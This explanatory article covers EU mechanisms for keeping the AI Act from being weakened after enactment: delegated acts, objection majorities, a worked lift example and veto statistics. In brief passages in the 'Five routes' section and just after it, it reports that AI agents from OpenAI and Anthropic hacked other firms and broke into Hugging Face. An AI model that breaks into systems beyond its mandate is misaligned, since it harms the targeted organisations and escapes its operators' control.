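# How legislatures try to stop AI safety laws from being weakened in implementation

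## How can a safety law be weakened after it has been passed?

AI safety laws require companies that build or sell artificial intelligence to limit certain risks, for instance by testing models before release, reporting accidents, or avoiding some uses altogether. The legislature writes the law in fairly general terms and leaves other bodies to write the detailed rules, set numerical thresholds, publish guidance and enforce the law. This is called delegation, and the executive, agency or committee that does the work is the implementing body. A law is weakened in implementation when any step after enactment makes a duty narrower, later, easier to avoid or less enforced than the statute provides.

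To try to keep a law from being weakened, legislatures can keep a right to block the detailed rules, set an expiry date on the powers they delegate, require regular reports, or write the statute so precisely that little is left to decide. Political scientists have studied these tools since the 1980s, mostly in the United States and on subjects far removed from AI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026, is the largest attempt so far to apply them to AI.

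### Why legislators hand the work over

An AI statute raises hundreds of technical questions, such as how to count the computing power used to train a model or what a test report must contain, and the answers go out of date. A parliament that voted on each question would have little time for anything else, and few legislators know the subject well enough to vote well. Delegating these decisions need not be irresponsible. The political scientist McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, compares delegation to seeing a doctor, who may in turn pass part of the job to a specialist.

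Legislators who agree that something must be done about a danger, but disagree on what, can also pass a vague law and leave an agency to settle the dispute. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the joint name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), quotes Morris Fiorina's 1979 verdict that members of Congress "let the agency take the blame and the Congressmen the credit". A law that is vague for this reason is hard to defend against later weakening, because the legislators never settled how strict it should be.

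Some Americans have objected to delegation since Jefferson's time, arguing that it lets unelected officials make law. McCubbins thinks these opponents have lost and asks whether elected politicians can manage what they delegate.

### The institutions and the AI Act

The European Commission is the European Union's executive, and with few exceptions only it may propose laws. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, amend and pass those laws. They can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot force it to make one. Once they have passed a law, the Commission also adopts much of the binding detail, publishes guidelines and asks European standards bodies for technical standards.

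In the United States, Congress leaves the implementation of laws to departments, agencies and independent commissions, most of whose heads the president appoints. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, take public comments and explain how the evidence supports its decision. Those who think an agency failed to do this can go to court. States have their own arrangements. Under California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general is responsible for penalties.

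The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that produce non-consensual sexual images. High-risk systems, such as software that sifts job applications or scores exams, will have to meet requirements for risk assessment, documentation and human oversight before they go on the market. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules, and the Act places no duties on spam filters and most other software. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots and agents run. Providers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, from biological weapons to loss of control. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August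 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can now also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. National authorities supervise most other systems.

### Five routes

A duty can shrink on its way from the statute to the company by at least five routes.

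1. Narrow interpretation: the implementing body reads the statute's terms so that they cover less. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches; an Office that settled for the narrowest reading would shrink the law without touching its text.
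2. Exemptions: an exception grows until it covers ordinary cases. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists research and development before release as outside the Act, and guidance could stretch "before release" to a model that its maker already uses every day in-house.
3. Changed thresholds: the number that triggers a duty moves. The 2024 text presumed systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and a move to 10^26 would lift that presumption from every model in between.
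4. Delay: the detail on which a duty depends comes late. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the first draft to 19 May.
5. Non-enforcement: the duty stands and nobody checks. Days before the AI Office gained its powers, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

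The narrow reading, the stretched exemption and the higher threshold are things the Commission could do, but the guidelines are already late and the staff is already small. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a European Commission press release from the end of July, still listed the high-risk guidelines as a draft.

Early enforcement has been mixed. Drawing on a European Parliament briefing, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance. The same article reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use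 its powers more actively. It has since begun to, though its staff of 36 is small for the job. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic followed by October. Parliament and the Council also vote on the EU's budget, so they are partly responsible for a shortage of inspectors.

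Some ways of weakening a law are easier to see than others. A new threshold is published as a legal text, so a legislator who dislikes it can point to it. A lenient interpretation may appear in a guidance document that few people outside the industry read. When a regulator doesn't enforce the law, there is no document for parliament to vote down.

### Weakening or adjustment?

A requirement can be relaxed without weakening the law. A statute may tell the implementing body to revise a threshold as technology changes, and officials who revise it for the reason the legislators had in mind are doing their job. If harmless models came to need as much computing power as only the most dangerous ones needed in 2024, raising the threshold would spare their makers some paperwork without making anyone less safe. The same increase would weaken the law if models between the old and new thresholds were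 still dangerous and officials raised it only because the makers had lobbied well. Whether a change weakens the law depends on whether the statute allows it and whether people end up as well protected as the legislators intended. Judging how well people are protected takes evidence about risk that the two sides seldom share.

The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act show how people can disagree about whether a change weakens a law. They moved the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission presents this as simplification, saying the rules will now apply once companies have the support they need to comply, especially technical standards. Someone refused a loan by software could reply that protection will come sixteen months late, and that the Commission had itself fallen behind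 with its guidelines. Both descriptions are accurate. Strictly speaking, the postponement is not weakening in implementation, because Parliament and the Council voted for it. The same amendments also added a prohibition and gave the AI Office more to supervise.

Weakening is much harder to prove when a statute uses vague terms than when it contains a number or a date. In the Commission's summary, the high-risk duties call for "adequate" risk assessment, "appropriate" human oversight and a "high level" of robustness. The legislators did not say how much oversight is appropriate, and perhaps could not have agreed. An implementing body that sets a low standard can therefore claim that it has not weakened the law, and it may be right.

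### Principals and agents

The standard theory of the problem comes from McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*. They asked how elected politicians, who have limited means of watching agencies, can get agencies to carry out their intentions. Their framework comes from economics, where a principal wants a task done and an agent does it. Agency loss is how much worse the agent's choice is for the principal than the choice the principal would have made. Supervising the agent also takes resources, so a sensible principal accepts some loss.

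McCubbins gives three conditions for such losses: the agent can act without asking first, the agent and the principal want different things, and the principal has no effective way to overturn the decision afterwards. If any of these is missing, the loss should be small. For example, an agency that shares the legislators' aims will mostly do what they would have done, even if it has wide discretion.

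Legislators find it hard to overturn an agency's decision because several parties must agree to do so. In the United States, a correcting statute needs the approval of the House, the Senate and normally the president. An agency that keeps one of the three content is safe from the other two. McNollgast add that this holds even if all three understand the subject as well as the agency does, so more expertise in the legislature would not solve the problem.

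Policy can move away from the enacted deal through bureaucratic drift or coalitional drift, a distinction usually traced to the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 work. Bureaucratic drift happens when the implementing body has different aims from the legislature that passed the law. It does not require bad faith; *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) lists capture by the regulated industry, officials' career hopes and habits of mind among its causes. Coalitional drift happens when a later legislature has different aims. As *A Race for the Regs* describes it, the majority that passed a law loses an election, and the new majority either repeals the law or, more easily, uses its oversight and control of funding to get the agency to apply it differently.

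Measures that reduce bureaucratic drift make coalitional drift easier, and vice versa. Any control that today's legislators keep over the implementing body passes to their successors, who may want to use it for the opposite purpose. An agency that politicians can't control is protected from the next majority, but it is also free to follow its own views. In the case of the AI Act, voters elected a new European Parliament in June 2024, just as the Act was becoming law, and that new Parliament agreed to the 2026 postponement.

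Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson distinguish drift from slack, their term for an agency not trying hard enough. Understaffing at an inspectorate looks like slack from outside, even though the officials may be working as hard as they can.

### Controls in advance and controls afterwards

Legislators can act before or after the implementing body decides. Beforehand, they can write detailed duties, set deadlines, divide a task between two agencies, or lay down a procedure that favours the people the law is supposed to help. McNollgast's best-known claim is that rules on notice, comment and evidence, which look like ordinary fairness, also stop an agency from presenting Congress with a finished policy without warning, and let politicians learn early who will be angry. Scholars call the deliberate tilting of such procedures "stacking the deck". McCubbins's example is the US Consumer Product Safety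 Commission, which at first had to contract out the writing of its rules. It could not afford to pay for the work, so the drafting fell to groups willing to cover the cost themselves.

After a law has passed, legislators can hold hearings, cut budgets, pass a new law or, if they have kept the right, veto a measure. Weingast called these sanctions "the big club behind the door". Officials who know about the sanctions avoid provoking them, so a legislature that never punishes anyone may still be in control, or it may have given up. The two cases look the same from outside, which makes the theory hard to test.

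Legislators can punish an agency for departing from a law only if somebody notices. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for those affected to complain. Fire alarms take legislators less effort and let them win the gratitude of constituents they help. But complaining takes time and money, so McNollgast show that a watchdog group that favours the statute's policy will complain only when the agency's departure from it hurts the group more than complaining would. A shrewd agency can therefore depart from the statute by just under that amount without drawing a complaint. This makes small weakenings the most likely kind, especially when the people a law protects are scattered and poor.

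The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on other companies' models. All three send reports about companies to the Commission. A complaint that the Commission itself is too lenient has to reach Parliament some other way.

*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the deck-stacking account by examining the comment procedure during a reform of what Medicare, the US health programme for the elderly, pays doctors. The account predicts that the agency would favour the doctors whom the reform was meant to benefit, but the agency responded more to those who expected to lose fees. This is a single case, and the paper acknowledges that Congress may have had influence by other means, but it is a reason not to assume that a procedure does what its designers hoped. *Delegation, Control, and the Study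 of Public Bureaucracy* (2012), a review of the field, praises the theory's progress but argues that its standard form has become limiting and in some respects misleading.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson model an overseer that can only approve or reject a new regulation. Such an overseer can raise the quality of what the agency produces, but it also leads the agency to put too much effort into what the overseer can see, such as a thick file of consultations, and too little into what it cannot. The overseer also cannot act if the agency proposes nothing. This limit matters a good deal for safety laws, where the usual fear is that the implementing body will do too little.

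### What a veto is worth

A small example shows when a right to object helps. Strictness is measured on a scale from 0, no duty at all, to 100, the harshest possible rule. Parliament wants 70, the Council 50 and the Commission 30. Parliament and the Council have compromised on a statute at 60, and the Commission now adopts the measure that settles how the duty works in practice. The example assumes that everyone knows what the others want, that voting itself has no drawbacks, that each body prefers the outcome closer to its own figure, and that a chamber that finds two outcomes equally good lets the Commission's measure stand.

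Suppose that neither chamber has a right to object, but that the two together can pass a correcting law without the Commission. If the Commission chose 30, or even 45, both chambers would prefer a stricter rule and would pass one. If it chose 50, the Council would have exactly what it wants and would refuse to go further, even though Parliament would like to return to 60. The Commission anticipates this and chooses 50. The rule ends up ten points weaker than the statute because the chambers, which together have the power to restore the original level, no longer both want to.

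If only the Commission may propose a law, as in the EU, it chooses 30 and proposes no correction. The result is 30.

If either chamber can object but only the Commission can propose measures, the outcome depends on the fallback, the rule that applies if a chamber blocks the measure. McNollgast call this the reversionary policy. If f is the fallback and p is the figure a chamber prefers, the chamber lets a measure x through when |x − p| ≤ |f − p|, meaning that the measure is at least as close to p as the fallback is.

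If the statute's 60 applies directly whenever a measure fails, Parliament objects to anything below 60 and the Council objects to anything above it, so the result is 60. But if the duty cannot operate without the measure, because companies would have no method or form for complying, the fallback is 0. Parliament dislikes 30 but dislikes 0 far more, so it does not object, and the result is 30, just as it would be without the right to object.

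Other fallbacks follow from the same rule:

| Fallback | Weakest measure Parliament accepts | Weakest measure the Council accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The value of a veto therefore depends on its fallback. As the bottom row shows, an extremely strict fallback protects the duty badly, because Parliament wants 70 and likes 40 as much as 100. A threat to let the harshest possible rule take effect works only if the chamber making the threat could accept that rule.

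A veto also cannot move a measure beyond what the fallback supports. If the fallback is 60, Parliament can use its veto to hold the Commission to 60, but not to get 70. McNollgast report the same asymmetry in American budgets. The president can use the veto to keep spending below what Congress wants, but not to raise it above that level.

Real legislators know less about one another than these do, and objecting takes time and uses up goodwill, so the Commission could probably get away with somewhat less than the table allows. The comparison between fallbacks still holds. If Parliament blocked a Commission act that raised the compute threshold for systemic risk, the old threshold would stay in place and the duty would continue. If it blocked the only text that told companies how to carry out a duty, the duty would have no effect, even though Parliament had meant to defend it. Legislators settle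 which position they will be in when they draft the statute, by either writing a default that works without the Commission's help or leaving a blank.

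## Can Parliament and Council block a Commission act that weakens the AI Act?

Either Parliament or the Council can block the act alone if it is a delegated act and enough members vote to object before the deadline. A delegated act is a Commission measure that adds to a law or rewrites parts of it. The Commission adopts it without a vote in Parliament or the Council, and it then enters into force unless one of them objects. Van der Mei's *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission Post Lisbon* calls this "ex post" control because the legislators respond to a finished text.

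The power to block a delegated act comes from Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU; EUR-Lex, 2016). The article allows Parliament and the Council to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law to the Commission. That law (the basic act) must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. It may also allow either chamber to revoke the delegation or to object to a delegated act before it takes effect, and the AI Act allows both. Guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards are not delegated acts, so Article 290 gives neither chamber a vote on them.

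### What the Commission may change

Article 97 of the AI Act governs fourteen delegated powers. The July 2026 amendments added two of them, in Articles 2(13) and 30(2). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 97* shows the old and new wording together. In the table below, a notified body is an organisation that a member state authorises to assess products before they go on sale.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Could this loosen a duty? |
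|---|---|---|
| 2(13) | Limit the duties on high-risk AI in regulated products where product law protects people at least as well | Yes, that is its purpose |
| 6(6) | Add or reword the conditions under which a system in a high-risk field escapes the high-risk duties | Yes |
| 6(7) | Delete such a condition | No, it tightens |
| 7(1) | Add uses to the high-risk list or reword entries | Mostly tightens, but a reworded entry could cover less |
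| 7(3) | Remove uses from the high-risk list | Yes |
| 11(3) | Update the contents of the technical file on a high-risk system | Slightly, by dropping an item |
| 30(2) | Change the list of AI types that describes what each notified body may assess | Only indirectly, if a broad category let a body assess systems it knows little about |
| 43(5) | Update the two procedures for checking a system before sale | Yes, by dropping a check |
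| 43(6) | Require outside assessment for uses that providers now check themselves | No, it tightens |
| 47(5) | Add items to the provider's declaration of conformity | No |
| 51(3) | Change the thresholds for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and add benchmarks | Yes, by raising a threshold |
| 52(4) | Specify and update the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk | Yes, by making the criteria harder to meet |
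| 53(5) | Set methods for measuring such things as a model's training compute and energy use | Yes, if the method gives figures that are too low |
| 53(6) | Update the documents that model providers owe to the AI Office and to firms that build on their models | Yes, by dropping an item |

Under Article 6(6), the Commission could exempt many companies from the high-risk duties with a short edit. Software in a high-risk field is already exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. If the Commission added a condition covering any system whose output a person reviews, a program that warns power grid operators of dangerous loads might also be exempt, since an operator reads each warning. The Commission would need "concrete and reliable evidence" that the newly exempt systems pose no significant risk. It also couldn't change the rule that systems which profile people are always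 high-risk, because that rule is outside the passage it may amend.

A higher compute threshold under Article 51(3) would shift work from companies to officials. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and has to make the argument that the model is harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but its staff must find the model and make the case. The legal test for moving the threshold is also loose. The Commission can exempt systems, shorten the high-risk list or limit duties for products only if overall protection does not fall, while Article 51(3) requires only that the thresholds reflect the state of the art.

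The power added in 2026 is the one most plainly meant to relax duties. Article 2(13), reprinted in full in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. These articles contain most of the Act's requirements for such systems, including risk management, data quality, automatic logs and human oversight. The Commission may limit a requirement only where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well on the same point. In recital 5, one of the numbered explanations at the head of EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators present the power as a way to spare manufacturers duplicate paperwork while keeping the level of protection. The Commission must adopt the acts setting these limits by 2 August 2027.

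If Parliament or the Council blocks a Commission act that would loosen a duty under one of these powers, the duty still applies in full. For example, if Parliament blocks an act under Article 2(13), manufacturers must meet the full set of duties from August 2028.

Machinery is in a worse position. The 2026 amendments took it out of the directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation through a separate delegated act. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) illustrates the gap with a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. Ståhl and Romani are officials of the European Trade Union Confederation and argue for workers, but their legal point doesn't depend on that. If MEPs blocked the machinery act because they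 found it too weak, the safeguards would still be missing.

### The votes and the deadline

The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. After adopting it, the Commission must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they then have three months to object. This is longer than the usual two months given in the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*. Either institution can extend the period by three months on its own initiative. The period ends early only if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

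In Parliament, an objection needs a majority of all members, which is 361 of 720. An MEP who abstains or is absent therefore has the same effect as one who votes against the objection. If 600 members vote, the objectors need about 60% of them, whereas an ordinary law can pass its first reading with a majority of the votes cast.

To object to a delegated act, the Council needs the votes of at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Votes on Commission proposals usually need only 55% of governments, with the same population share. Article 238(2) of the Treaty, on EUR-Lex, raises the 55% to 72% when the Council is not acting on a proposal from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, and an objection to a delegated act is not a vote on a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* calls this higher threshold the reinforced qualified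 majority.

Both chambers therefore find it harder to block a Commission act that weakens a law than to pass the law itself. In the Council, fifteen governments can be enough to adopt a law, but it takes twenty to object to the Commission's act, so any eight can prevent an objection by abstaining. The act needs no votes in favour and can enter into force even if 360 MEPs and 19 governments oppose it.

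### A delegated act on lifts

Suppose that on 2 August 2027, the last day allowed, the Commission adopts an act under Article 2(13) and notifies Parliament and the Council. The act exempts makers of AI systems that control lift doors from having to build in automatic logs, on the ground that lift safety law already protects passengers equally well. Some MEPs disagree because they fear that, after an accident, an inspector would have no way to find out what the software had detected.

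The three months end on 2 November 2027, though a public holiday can extend such a deadline by a day. Parliament normally holds no plenary sessions in August, so the objectors lose the first few weeks. In early October Parliament asks for the extension, which the Commission cannot refuse, and the deadline moves to 2 February 2028. The responsible committees draft a motion to object and pass it in November.

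The full Parliament votes on 19 January 2028, with 352 members supporting the objection, 268 opposing it and 20 abstaining. The objection fails because it needs 361 votes, nine more than it receives. In the Council, 17 governments want to object, but 20 are needed.

The period ends on 2 February. The Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and it enters into force later that month. Lift makers do not have to build the logs when the duties for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028.

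Nine more votes against the act in Parliament would have blocked it, whatever the Council's position, and the logging requirement would have applied to lift makers from August. The Commission could have tried again with a narrower text, but it would have had to notify that text by about 2 May 2028 for a new three-month objection period to end before the duties began, unless Parliament and the Council both cleared it sooner. If neither had opposed the original act, both could have told the Commission in September 2027 that they would not object, and the act could have entered into force that autumn.

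### Taking the power away

Either chamber can also revoke a delegated power at any time, by the same majorities. According to the Council of the EU, a chamber can do so even before the Commission has presented an act. The revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published, or on a later date that the chamber chooses, and ends only the powers named in the decision.

MEPs who distrusted the power in Article 2(13) could revoke it now and leave the other thirteen powers in place. The full duties would then apply to every product the article covers. Revoking the power in Article 51(3) would be riskier for them, because the Commission needs it to lower the compute threshold as well as to raise it, and to add benchmarks that identify dangerous models trained with little computing power.

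Revocation does not affect acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the Article 2(13) power in March 2028, the act on lifts would remain valid, and the Commission could no longer use that power to repeal it. Removing the act would then probably require a new statute, which only the Commission may propose, or a court judgment.

### All or nothing

Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act or object to part of it. The Commission decides what goes into each act, so it could put the exemption for lifts in the same act as twenty harmless ones. MEPs who wanted to keep the logging requirement for lifts would then have to reject the whole act and justify to manufacturers of the other twenty products why they still had to do duplicate paperwork.

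*The 'Taxonomy Delegated Act'* (Repasi, 2022) argues that a right to object cannot make up for handing the Commission a political decision, and that such decisions must stay with the legislators. Repasi, a law professor and Social Democrat MEP, was writing days after Parliament failed to block a Commission act that classed some nuclear and gas power as environmentally sustainable for investors. Repasi accepts that objecting to an act or revoking the Commission's delegated power expresses a political choice of a kind, but one that is too narrow in Repasi's view. In ordinary lawmaking, MEPs can table amendments and decide by a majority of those present. Under Article 290, they can only accept or reject the whole act, and rejecting it takes a majority of all members.

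Repasi had voted for the objection, but its defeat is weak evidence that the required majority is too high. Only 278 MEPs supported the objection and 328 opposed it, so it would also have failed under a simple majority. The complaint about amendments is stronger, though MEPs have a partial remedy. They can tell the Commission which changes would satisfy them and threaten to object unless it makes them. How well that works depends on whether the Commission believes they can get 361 votes.

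The argument's main legal basis is the rule that a legislature may not delegate the essential elements of a law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this rule in September 2012 in case C-355/10, when it struck down rules for guarding the EU's sea borders because they went beyond what the legislators could delegate. Repasi quotes the Court's statement that provisions requiring political choices that belong to the legislature "cannot be delegated". He also quotes its explanation that such choices arise when someone has to weigh conflicting interests on the basis of several assessments.

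The act on lifts could rest on a technical finding or on a weighing of conflicting interests. If the Commission compares the AI Act with lift safety law and finds that both give an inspector the same evidence, that is a technical finding. If it decides that cheaper lifts are worth somewhat poorer evidence after an accident, it has weighed conflicting interests and also broken the conditions in Article 2(13). Officials who weighed interests would presumably still describe their decision as a technical finding, and a court would have to judge from the file which it was.

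A further limit is that Article 2(13) allows the Commission only to "supplement" the AI Act. In a 2016 judgment on an EU infrastructure fund, case C-286/14, the Court held that a power to supplement lets the Commission fill in details that the legislators left open, but not change what they wrote. Articles 6(6), 7(3) and 51(3) do let the Commission amend the text of the Act.

Parliament, the Council or any member state can ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act, and a member state can do this without the support of nineteen others. Austria sued over the nuclear and gas act after Parliament had let it through. The act stayed in force for the almost three years it took the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to rule. In September 2025 the court dismissed the case and held that the Commission had stayed within its powers. Governments openly disagree about whether nuclear power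 is sustainable, yet the judges accepted that the Commission may decide the question. They therefore seem unlikely to find many political choices in an act about the door controls of a lift. The essential-elements rule probably protects the AI Act against an extreme measure, such as an act that emptied the high-risk list, but does little against a modest one.

### No delegated act so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have adopted no delegated acts under the AI Act, so Parliament and the Council have had none to object to. The Commission's overview of the Act lists the guidelines, codes of practice and template for summarising training data that it has issued, but no delegated acts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated after the July amendments, lists the acts under Article 2(13) as still to come.

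The statute sets no deadline for most of the other powers, so the Commission can choose when to use them. In an internal note from February 2026, which the news service MLex saw and LexisNexis (2026) summarises, the Commission ranked the further measures due under the AI Act and marked some as "de-prioritised". It is unclear from the note whether the Commission still meant to adopt those measures. Unless it uses another power sooner, the first delegated act to reach Parliament and the Council will be one that limits duties for AI in products, due by 2 August 2027.

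## How often are objections used, and does the threat of one change anything?

Parliament has blocked roughly one delegated act in a hundred since December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty introduced such acts. The Council has made even fewer objections, according to the available counts. MEPs have also won some changes by threatening to object, but nobody has measured how many, so the low number of vetoes is hard to interpret.

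### One act in a hundred

Before Lisbon, the two chambers had a narrower veto under the "regulatory procedure with scrutiny" (RPS), which dates from 2006 and still applies to some older laws. A chamber can veto an RPS measure only on legal grounds, such as the measure exceeding the Commission's powers or contradicting the aim of the law, but it can veto a delegated act for any reason. Kaeding and Stack (2015), in *Legislative Scrutiny*, found very few vetoes by either chamber from June 2006 to April 2014, no significant increase after Lisbon, and no significant difference between Parliament and the Council.

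In *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, Kaeding (2017) counted objections to delegated acts only. Between December 2009 and April 2017, the Commission sent 545 of these acts to Parliament and the Council, and MEPs considered objecting to 33. Committees rejected 16 of the proposed objections, the full Parliament failed to pass another 11, and six succeeded. Those six are 1.1% of the acts, slightly more than the "less than 1 per cent" Kaeding reports.

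Three of the six vetoes came from the environment committee, which also covered public health and food safety. They concerned nanomaterials in food, cadmium in lighting and displays, and baby food. Environmental acts made up only 14% of the total, so MEPs seem more willing to object when health is at stake. Six cases are too few to be sure, though.

An earlier European Parliament report gives the number of vetoes up to the 2019 election. The Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* extends the count to July 2024, so readers can compare the two periods.

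| Period | Delegated acts received | Blocked by Parliament | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to mid-2019 | 812 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Mid-2019 to July 2024 | 901 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Whole period | 1,713 | 16 | 0.9% |

Under the older procedure, Parliament blocked 19 of the 1,976 measures (1.0%) it received between 2007 and 2024. So the freedom to object for any reason has made no visible difference to how often MEPs object.

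They have vetoed at least one more act since, on biofuels in July 2026, bringing the total to at least 17. MEPs clear acts early more often than they block them. Parliament gave 36 early clearances for delegated acts between 2019 and 2024. It attributed this partly to the pandemic, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and partly to the Commission adopting acts too late to wait for the normal period to end.

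The Council objected to only two of Kaeding's 545 acts. One set rules for access to the secure signal of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and the other set a format for reporting research spending. Kaeding had expected the Council to object more often than Parliament, because 28 governments can agree more easily than 751 MEPs. Under the older procedure it did. Kaeding and Stack count 12 vetoes by the Council and eight by Parliament between 2006 and 2016. But six of the Council's 12 came from a single quarrel in July 2008. According to Kaeding and Hardacre (2011), in *The European Parliament and the Future of Comitology after Lisbon*, governments were objecting to having to draw up tables matching their national laws to EU rules, not to the content of the six measures.

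### Costly votes or a cautious Commission?

One explanation for the low numbers is that objecting takes a lot of work for little reward. Someone has to notice the act, understand a technical text, persuade a committee and then find an absolute majority, all within a few months. Committees and the full Parliament usually meet only about once a month. Few voters will hear of the result. If this is the main reason objections are rare, the Commission can weaken many duties before anyone stops it.

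The other explanation is latent control, a term from Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast's 1989 theory of how politicians control agencies. It means influence that comes from the possibility of a veto rather than its use. The Commission is not directly elected and will have to deal with the same chambers over hundreds of later acts, so it has reason to avoid a public defeat. It may write drafts that MEPs will accept, or change a draft when they complain. If so, Parliament could get what it wanted in a year without vetoes.

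Kaeding and Stack combine the two explanations. Drawing partly on American experience with a similar veto, they argue that the effort required discourages MEPs from voting on objections, and that the Commission's caution lets them bargain instead. But the Commission also knows how much effort an objection takes. If it thinks MEPs will never assemble a majority, it has little reason to bargain.

The Commission does better to concede to a threatened objection when c < qL, where c is what it loses by conceding, L is what it would lose in a defeat, and q is the probability that the objection passes. For an act picked at random, q is about 0.01, so only a very small concession is worth making. Among objections to delegated acts that reached the full Parliament between 2019 and 2024, six passed and 15 failed, which puts q near 0.3 at that stage. The Commission should then be willing to give up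 almost a third of what it would lose in a defeat. The estimate is rough, since these were the disputes that nobody had settled beforehand, but it suggests that most concessions should come late, when a committee is about to vote.

A third possibility, which Kaeding and Hardacre include among their explanations, is that most delegated acts are too dull to fight over. This is plausible, given that they include regulations on matters such as the private storage of farm produce. If so, we could infer little about power from the rarity of vetoes, because the Commission and Parliament would have had nothing to disagree about.

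### Why the count cannot decide

The share of acts that Parliament blocks, v, is the product of two numbers:

v = d × s

Here d is the share of acts that a majority of MEPs would want to block if they had studied them, and s is the share of those acts that they manage to block. A veto rate of 1% could mean that a majority would want to block only 1% of acts and blocks all of them (d = 1%, s = 100%). It could also mean that a majority would want to block half of all acts but blocks only 2% of that half (d = 50%, s = 2%).

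A small d, even if reliably measured, would not show whether the right to object had changed anything. The Commission might have given way in advance to avoid an objection, or it might have wanted the same thing as Parliament from the start.

A rise in vetoes would be no easier to interpret, because it could mean that MEPs had become more vigilant or that the Commission had stopped listening to them. In the simple bargaining model set out earlier, vetoes never occur. In practice, they happen when the Commission misjudges Parliament or would rather be vetoed than concede a point.

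### What the traces of bargaining show

Kaeding describes how Parliament's economic committee publicly discussed one or two delegated acts, chosen by the political groups, about once a month. Some of these discussions took place before the Commission had adopted the act, when it could still change the text. For financial rules, three EU agencies consult the industry and write a first version, and the Commission must go back to them if it wants to change the substance. MEPs who have followed the consultation can intervene at that point.

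The European Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs has kept holding scrutiny sessions, and its *ECON Activity Report 2019-2024* has an annex on them. But the sessions can cover only some of the delegated acts the committee receives. From 2014 to 2016 the Commission sent Parliament 422 delegated acts. If 31% of them concerned monetary affairs, the share Kaeding gives for the whole period, the committee received about 44 a year and had time to discuss between 12 and 24. That is a respectable share, and it is evidence against the idea that MEPs pay no attention. The figures don't show whether the Commission changed anything after a session, which Kaeding did not set out to measure.

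Better evidence comes from two objections that committees of MEPs drafted but dropped before voting, after the Commission promised in writing to make the changes they wanted in a later revision. One concerned animal testing. The other concerned "loop belts", which strap a small child to an adult's lap on an aeroplane. The rules still allowed these belts, although tests in the 1990s had shown that they could injure children. Both concessions came at the committee stage, as the odds would suggest.

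Both cases arose under the older procedure, though, and in both the Commission made a promise instead of amending the text. Kaeding and Hardacre warn that the Commission may not keep such a promise after a long wait or a change of commissioner. They did not establish whether it kept these two promises. Loop belts could presumably stay in use until the Commission acted, so the measure MEPs thought dangerous took effect in the meantime.

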